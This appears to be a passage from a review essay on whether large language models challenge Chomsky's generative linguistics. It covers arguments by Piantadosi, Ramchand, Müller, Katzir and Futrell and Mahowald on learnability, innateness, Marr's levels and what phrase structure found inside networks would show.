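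Piantadosi thinks Chomsky's idea that many languages are hierarchical is "likely to be correct", and he doesn't use either argument against hierarchy. He cites Hewitt and Manning's structural probe as evidence that networks represent hierarchy. When he asked ChatGPT in early 2023 to turn the statement about the accordion into a question, it put the right *is* at the front. He thinks a network could have learned linear rules, but its training text leads it to hierarchical ones.

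So he accepts the descriptive claim, at least for many languages, and attacks the impossibility claim and the innateness claim. He also praises Chomsky for treating language as real mental computation, which is close to the basic psychological claim. But he doubts that networks represent sentences in the form that generative syntax predicts. For example, a network may have similar activations for a question and a statement without ever deriving the question from the statement.

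### Whether a trained model is a theory

Piantadosi uses an example from physics to explain how a set of fitted numbers can be a theory. Suppose a physicist doesn't know whether gravity weakens in proportion to distance, r, or to the square of distance. A single formula can cover both possibilities:

F(r, α) = α · 1/r + (1 − α) · 1/r²

If α is 1, only the first term remains, and if α is 0, only the second. At a distance of 2, the formula gives a force of 1/4 + α/4. If the physicist measures a force of 1/4, α must be 0, so the inverse-square law is correct, and fitting a number has decided between two theories. Piantadosi argues that training a language model does the same across a huge space of possible theories, picking one that makes the training text as probable as possible.

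Ramchand (2025), in *Is it the end of Generative linguistics as we know it?*, replies that the physicist knows what α = 0 means only because she wrote both laws into the formula. Nobody writes candidate grammars into a transformer. A transformer can approximate almost any function, so after training it is like a machine that gives the right force at every distance without showing the equation.

Piantadosi admits that nobody fully understands how the models represent language. But he doesn't think a theory has to be something people can grasp intuitively. There is probably no simple theory of why a share has a particular price, and there might not be one of language either.

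Müller (2025), in *Large Language Models*, imagines a perfect copy of someone's brain. The copy could do everything with language that the person could, but linguists would still have to work out how it did so, just as they do with people. Müller is replying mainly to Ben Ambridge and Liam Blything, who wrote that "the model is the theory" and also that the theory is the computer code behind the model. Müller points out that the model and the code are different things. Programmers know what the code does, but what the trained network does also depends on the text it was trained on.

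The copied brain is a convincing example. A trained network is more like a speaker of English than a grammar of English. But Ramchand goes too far in suggesting that nobody can extract anything general from a trained network. Researchers have found a record of dependency trees in BERT and a shared record of fillers in the Pythia models. They described these findings in linguists' terms, however, and Müller notes that Hewitt and Manning could look for dependencies only because the linguist Lucien Tesnière had already developed the concept. Researchers still write down a theory of the network and test it on the network.

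This weakens the first step of the argument about theories. The next step, that the models predict better, has more support. Piantadosi reports that a version of GPT-2 scored nearly 90 per cent on SyntaxGym, a public collection of grammatical tests, and that supporters of Chomsky's recent theory appeared never to have tried the tests. Cristiano Chesi raised a similar concern in *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?* (2024), which opened an exchange in the *Italian Journal of Linguistics*. According to Ramchand's reply, Chesi thinks linguists need to formulate the theory more precisely and consistently so that they can compare its predictions with those of language models on standard tests.

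Ramchand agrees about the lack of precision, but points out that it isn't a fault of generative linguistics as a whole. Two other generative frameworks, LFG and HPSG, have long had strict formal versions, and their supporters have worked closely with computational linguists. She also objects that two things aren't theories in the same sense just because they can be given the same test; a good student might outscore a textbook without being a better account of the subject.

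That answers the claim that the models are theories, but not the complaint about testing. A grammar that covers only a few constructions at a time may never be tested on many of the sentences it would get wrong, whereas a language model has to assign a probability to every sentence it is given.

### Whether models work as people do

Even a model that behaves like a person might work nothing like one. Bever, Chomsky and colleagues (2023) regard today's networks as engineering achievements but poor models of the mind and brain. Kodner and colleagues compare this to two clocks that look alike and keep the same time. Someone who opens one and finds a digital mechanism can't conclude that the other is digital too. Rawski and Baumont also argued, in a one-page reply to Piantadosi, that similar behavior doesn't prove a similar mechanism.

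Piantadosi agrees that the inference isn't deductively valid, but says that very little in science is. If the equations of thermodynamics correctly predict how a steam engine behaves, that is a reason to believe them. Bayes' rule shows what is right in both positions. For two possible mechanisms, A and B:

P(A | behaviour) / P(B | behaviour) = [P(behaviour | A) / P(behaviour | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

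If a digital clock and an analogue clock would both show the right time, the first factor on the right is 1, and we learn nothing about the mechanism from seeing the right time. The steam engine is good evidence because rival theories would have predicted something else. So the useful evidence is behaviour that a human-like mechanism would produce and other mechanisms wouldn't.

Errors are useful evidence about how a network learns, because it could get every adult form right and still show by its errors that it had learned differently from children. Kodner and colleagues discuss children who say *feeled* instead of *felt*, treating an irregular verb as regular. Such errors make up 5 to 10 per cent of what children produce in studies of English, German and Spanish. The opposite error, such as making *wang* from *wing* by analogy with *sang*, occurs less than 0.2 per cent of the time in English.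 Networks trained on past tenses have failed to reproduce this difference since the 1980s, and they depend more than children do on how common each pattern is. These networks learned verb forms rather than sentences, so the evidence about syntax is indirect.

Piantadosi agrees with Warstadt and Bowman that a network's successes are more informative than its failures, since a better network might succeed where this one failed. Kodner and colleagues think failures are more informative, because a failure shows that this network, trained in this way, is not a good model of people, while a success may come from a shortcut. The disagreement mostly disappears once we separate the argument that a learner can do without some principle from the argument that it resembles a child. A single genuine success is enough for the first, but the second also requires the learner to fail where children fail.

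Katzir compares how people and language models handle difficult sentences. People who can't at first say who did what in *The mouse that the cat that the dog painted taught sang* can often work it out with more time. GPT-3.5 couldn't say who did what either, and telling it to think longer didn't help. Katzir concludes from this that a model's mistakes always show faulty knowledge.

Lampinen's later results on nested clauses weaken this argument. A system that fails at first but succeeds after a few examples has something like the distinction between competence and performance, whether or not the cause is the same as in people.

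Fox and Katzir later argued that anything without this distinction can't be a scientific theory of language. Müller opposes the view that models are theories, but he rejects this argument because many usage-based linguists also deny the distinction. He thinks they are mistaken but still counts their accounts as theories.

Katzir has a better argument from what languages have in common. To check whether *every boy smokes*, *some boys smoke* or *most boys smoke* is true, you need to look only at the boys. If there were a word *gleeb*, and *gleeb boys smoke* meant that there are more boys than smokers, you would also have to count the smokers who aren't boys. No known language has a word like *gleeb* in this role, though the meaning isn't strange, since the verb *outnumber* expresses it. Linguists explain such gaps by biases in the human learner, and Katzir sees no reason to think that language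 models share those biases.

Piantadosi answers that experiments in which children learn such words have had mixed results, and that more general principles might explain the gap. He also thinks that memory, culture and the needs of communication shape languages, so a pattern every language shares need not come from an innate rule. This is reasonable, but it means the model is only part of the explanation. If communication explains why no language has *gleeb*, a network trained on English doesn't contain that explanation, even if it uses *every* well.

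### "Anything goes"

Chomsky objects that language models are too flexible to explain anything. In a message to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted by Piantadosi, he imagined someone at a physics conference announcing a theory that accounts for everything in two words: "Anything goes." The theory fits all the laws of nature, but it would also fit impossible ones. Similarly, a learner that could acquire any language wouldn't explain why human languages are the way they are.

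Piantadosi has two answers. First, a trained model isn't compatible with everything, because it gives some strings a much higher probability than others. Second, learners that could represent the same things may differ greatly in what they actually learn. A network with three layers can approximate any computable function, but it would be bad at predicting text. LSTMs are better at it, and transformers are better still. Each design therefore has tendencies that researchers can compare with people's. The experiments with altered English support this, since GPT-2 learned some versions more easily than others.

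The second answer is good, but it complicates his own argument about learning. He had presented the models' success as a victory for learning in a relatively unconstrained space. If every network has biases, and some biases work much better than others, a critic can say that the successful networks had the necessary constraints all along.

Kodner and colleagues cite results from computational learning theory, the mathematical study of what a learner can acquire from what data, and conclude that no learner can acquire every computable language with a realistic amount of data and computing time. Piantadosi relies on a well-known result by Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi, which describes an ideal learner that can acquire any computable language from examples. But this learner has to perform calculations that no computer can carry out. Piantadosi had also suggested that researchers might build better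 biases into networks so that the networks could learn from less text. Kodner and colleagues ask what these biases would be "if not some form of the Universal Grammar".

Piantadosi replies that a large space of possibilities doesn't always require a lot of data, since each bit of information can rule out half of the likely hypotheses. At that rate, 30 bits would be enough to pick out one grammar from a billion. This is the best case, though, because a real sentence may fit nearly all the grammars a learner is still considering. The learner also needs a practical way to search through them.

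His reply to the question about Universal Grammar is stronger. If every useful bias counts as Universal Grammar, Universal Grammar exists by definition, and even a tendency to connect nearby words would be part of it. The innateness claim is about a bias specific to language, and transformers working better than LSTMs is not evidence that people have one.

Futrell and Mahowald draw a more moderate conclusion from the same facts. They think a learner's biases can be soft preferences rather than strict limits on which grammars it considers, and that many of them may be useful for tasks other than language. They allow that some human biases could still be innate and specific to language, but they think the models show that a learner can succeed even if not all of its biases are.

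### Whether anyone holds the view that Piantadosi attacks

The argument about learning also works only if generative linguists claimed that the principles were necessary. Ramchand replies that few working generative linguists believe in a detailed inborn blueprint of grammatical rules. In 2002, Chomsky moved to a smaller claim, that people have an innate capacity for recursion, which lets hierarchical structures develop as a child learns a language. A network that learns hierarchy from text doesn't contradict that claim.

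But Piantadosi did not invent the stronger view. His undergraduate textbook offered a proof that parts of syntax must be innate because nobody can learn an infinite system, and Legate and Yang called innateness "an empirical conclusion". In 2015, Everaert and colleagues still appealed to innate structures specific to language. The weaker claim is also less useful, because a child with a capacity for recursion could still form questions using the linear rule.

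Müller agrees with Piantadosi that the innateness claim is wrong, but thinks linguists knew this long before ChatGPT. For example, some versions of the theory would have required information about parts of speech to be in our genes, which Müller considers biologically implausible. Müller also repeats other linguists' argument that if children can learn idioms and other irregular parts of a language from experience, they should be able to learn the regular parts too. That argument is weak because a child can memorize *kick the bucket* after hearing it, but has to apply the rule for questions to sentences that nobody has said before.

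Müller argues that language models don't refute Chomsky, because they differ too much from brains and learn in a different way. But Müller thinks their success makes it more plausible that people need no innate knowledge specific to language. Ramchand rejects even this weaker conclusion, because the models learn from far more words than children hear and have a different task. They are trained to predict the next word, while a child is trying to understand other people and get a response from them.

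Müller's position is easier to defend. The models have removed a premise of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, and losing a reason for a belief should usually make us less confident in it. The more someone relied on that argument, the more their confidence should fall, so it should fall a lot for anyone who thought the argument was a proof.

### Levels of explanation

Futrell and Mahowald take a middle position. They consider linguistic theory the best available account of what speakers know. But they think linguists can use language models as biologists use model organisms, to find out how a system might learn and represent grammatical structure. The commentaries on their article include objections based on the work of David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision.

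Marr distinguished three levels at which we can explain a system that processes information. The computational level specifies what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level specifies how it represents the problem and what steps it takes. The implementational level specifies the physical parts that carry out the steps. A schoolchild and a pocket calculator that multiply 17 by 24 solve the same problem at the computational level. Their algorithms differ, because the child works digit by digit in decimal while the calculator works in binary. They also differ at the implementational level, since the child uses a brain instead of transistors.

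According to Futrell and Mahowald, Philip Resnik accepts that models and people may behave alike but doubts that this tells us how people process sentences. He imagines aliens who learn to produce language by reading all the text ever written, and asks why we would expect to find the mechanisms people use even if we could examine the aliens' brains. Nair and Phillips similarly think the models are useful for estimating how difficult a word is to process, but that finding out what the mind does at each step is a different project.

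Futrell and Mahowald expect more similarity than Resnik does. One reason is that a difficult task may have few good solutions, so different systems may arrive at similar ones. They point to vision, where artificial networks and brains have turned out to have much in common. Resnik answers that language is several separate tasks rather than one difficult one, and that two animals can solve the same problem differently. Dolphins, for example, find prey by listening for echoes, while sharks sense electric fields.

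Futrell and Mahowald reply that dolphin scientists would still learn a lot from a shark. The scientists probably would, but mainly about what kinds of mechanism are possible, and they would still have to study dolphins to find out that dolphins use echoes.

Marr's levels are also a problem for generative linguists. Ramchand admits that they have kept to the computational level and used this as an excuse not to explain how the mind uses a grammar. As a result, their theories don't predict how long people take to read a sentence or what happens in their brains. Ramchand wants them to develop theories that do, and to use neural networks to test those theories. If a generative linguist rejects language models because nobody has matched their algorithms to the mind's, the same objection applies to most generative grammars.

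### Showing what is possible

*Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (Suzuki and Sugawara, 2026) uses a distinction from the philosophy of science to explain what the models can prove. A "how-possibly" explanation shows one way something could happen, while a "how-actually" explanation identifies the mechanism that makes it happen. A model can give a good how-possibly explanation even if it isn't meant to give a how-actually one.

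Their main example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling placed two kinds of counter on a grid and moved any counter that had too few neighbours of its own kind. Even when the threshold was only about a third, the two kinds ended up in separate areas. The model undermines the belief that segregation always requires strong prejudice, even though it doesn't resemble a city in any detail or show why any real city is segregated.

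Language models can undermine a claim about grammar in the same way. If someone says that no learner can acquire structure-dependent rules without innate grammatical principles, a network that acquires them without such principles is a counterexample, even if it has nothing in common with a brain. Suzuki and Sugawara add that the example has to be credible to people who know the subject. Any successful network is enough to counter the general claim, but to counter a claim about children, the network would have to learn under conditions that a child could plausibly face, which rules out training on trillions of words.

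A model would have to meet stricter conditions to explain how people use language. It would have to take in the same kind of input as people and predict a wide range of their behaviour. Its internal workings would also have to correspond to those of a human brain about as closely as one person's brain does to another's. Suzuki and Sugawara think some image-recognition networks come close to this. The networks' lower layers predict activity in early visual areas of the brain, and their higher layers in later ones.

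The evidence for language is weaker. Surprisal from language models underestimates how much readers slow down at garden-path sentences such as *The horse raced past the barn fell*, which readers initially parse incorrectly. One study found that transformers predicted a large share of the brain's response to sentences, but a reanalysis attributed much of this success to simple features such as sentence length and word position. Neuroscientists also disagree on the exact boundaries of Broca's area, so it is hard to say what a good match between a model and the brain would look like.

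Suzuki and Sugawara conclude that both sides take all-or-nothing positions. In their view, Kodner and colleagues dismiss the models for not showing how people actually learn language, while Piantadosi treats a possible way of learning language as the actual one. This is a little unfair to both. Kodner and colleagues accept that a model can prove that a procedure is possible, and Piantadosi lists showing what is possible among the models' main contributions. The criticism does apply to Piantadosi's argument about theories, which requires the models to be good accounts of human language. It doesn't affect his argument about learning, which only requires the models to show a possible way of learning language.

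### If a network contained phrase structure

Suppose researchers train a network on strings alone and find something like phrase structure inside it. By altering the activations, they also show that the network uses this structure to predict the next word, even for words and constructions they hadn't used to find the structure. Would this refute generative linguistics or confirm it?

Some researchers think the success of language models could confirm generative theory. Futrell and Mahowald write that if a learner with few biases arrived at the representations linguists had proposed, they would count it as "a striking victory for generativism". They agree with McCoy that this may already have happened to some extent, though they think the idea needs much more testing. Ramchand is less cautious and writes that the models "figure out for themselves in some sense that Chomsky is right", because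 they predict words better once they have inferred hidden structure.

Portelance and Jasbi connect this answer to a distinction Chomsky made in 1957. A discovery procedure takes a collection of sentences and produces a grammar. An evaluation procedure has the easier task of comparing grammars that linguists have already written and choosing the best. Chomsky thought discovery procedures would be too complicated to work out, and generative linguists have mostly relied on evaluation. Portelance and Jasbi suggest that an untrained network, together with its training method, is a promising discovery procedure. If it grouped words into phrases, it would have reached a result similar to Chomsky's grammars without being given them.

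They also use Chomsky's three standards for a grammar. A grammar is observationally adequate if it allows the right sentences, and descriptively adequate if it also gives them the right structures. It is explanatorily adequate if it also accounts for how a child arrives at this grammar from the language children hear. The imaginary network would partly meet the second standard. It would not meet the third unless it had learned from roughly what a child hears.

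The other answer is that finding phrases in a language model would be a defeat for generative theory. Piantadosi would say that nobody had to build them in. Futrell and Mahowald, despite what they say about a victory, think the success of language models so far favours the usage-based tradition. Its main weakness was that it couldn't explain how words combine into nested phrases, and a network that learned phrases from the contexts in which words occur would fill that gap. A usage-based researcher in the 1980s, they argue, could look at today's models and say "I knew it could work", but a generative linguist of the time could not. They add that this would have been different if engineers had built the models by scaling up parsers based on Chomsky's theory.

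Some commentators doubt that the models support usage-based linguistics either. Bunzeck and colleagues object that using language means interacting with people, which a network trained only on text has never done. Futrell and Mahowald acknowledge this objection.

The two answers are compatible because they concern different claims. Finding phrases in a language model would support the descriptive claim that sentences have phrases, and it would refute the claim that nobody could learn this from strings. We can fairly judge the traditions by which of them expected the result, but that doesn't change what was found.

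The confirmation would also be narrower than it sounds, because many linguists who reject Chomsky's theories believe in phrases. How much it helped any particular theory would depend on exactly what the researchers found:

| Finding inside the network | Theory it would favour |
|---|---|
| Phrases that can contain other phrases of the same kind | Any theory with constituents, including HPSG |
| Pairs of items combined without regard to order, with word order worked out separately | Merge |
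| Links between words, but no units like *big dog* inside a larger phrase | Dependency grammar |
| Many stored patterns, each with its own slots to fill | Usage-based theories |

Lupyan calls it "self-serving and unscientific" to judge models by how well they fit one particular theory of language. A study would avoid this objection if it could produce any of the four results, rather than testing only for Merge.

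Futrell and Mahowald don't expect to find a neat grammatical algorithm in a network or in a brain. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of a real pattern, a description that explains and predicts what a system does even if no single part of the system corresponds to it. For example, most people believe that the moon isn't made of cheese, although few have ever had the thought, and there may be nothing in their heads that corresponds to this particular belief. Phrases, too, could be real patterns in a network or a brain.

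This standard is sensible, but it makes it easier for researchers to find whatever they are looking for, especially if their interpretation method is flexible enough to impose structure of its own. They can guard against this by comparing theories on sentences where the theories predict different behaviour. If phrases and dependencies led to the same predictions about everything the network does, finding one in the network would not be evidence against the other.
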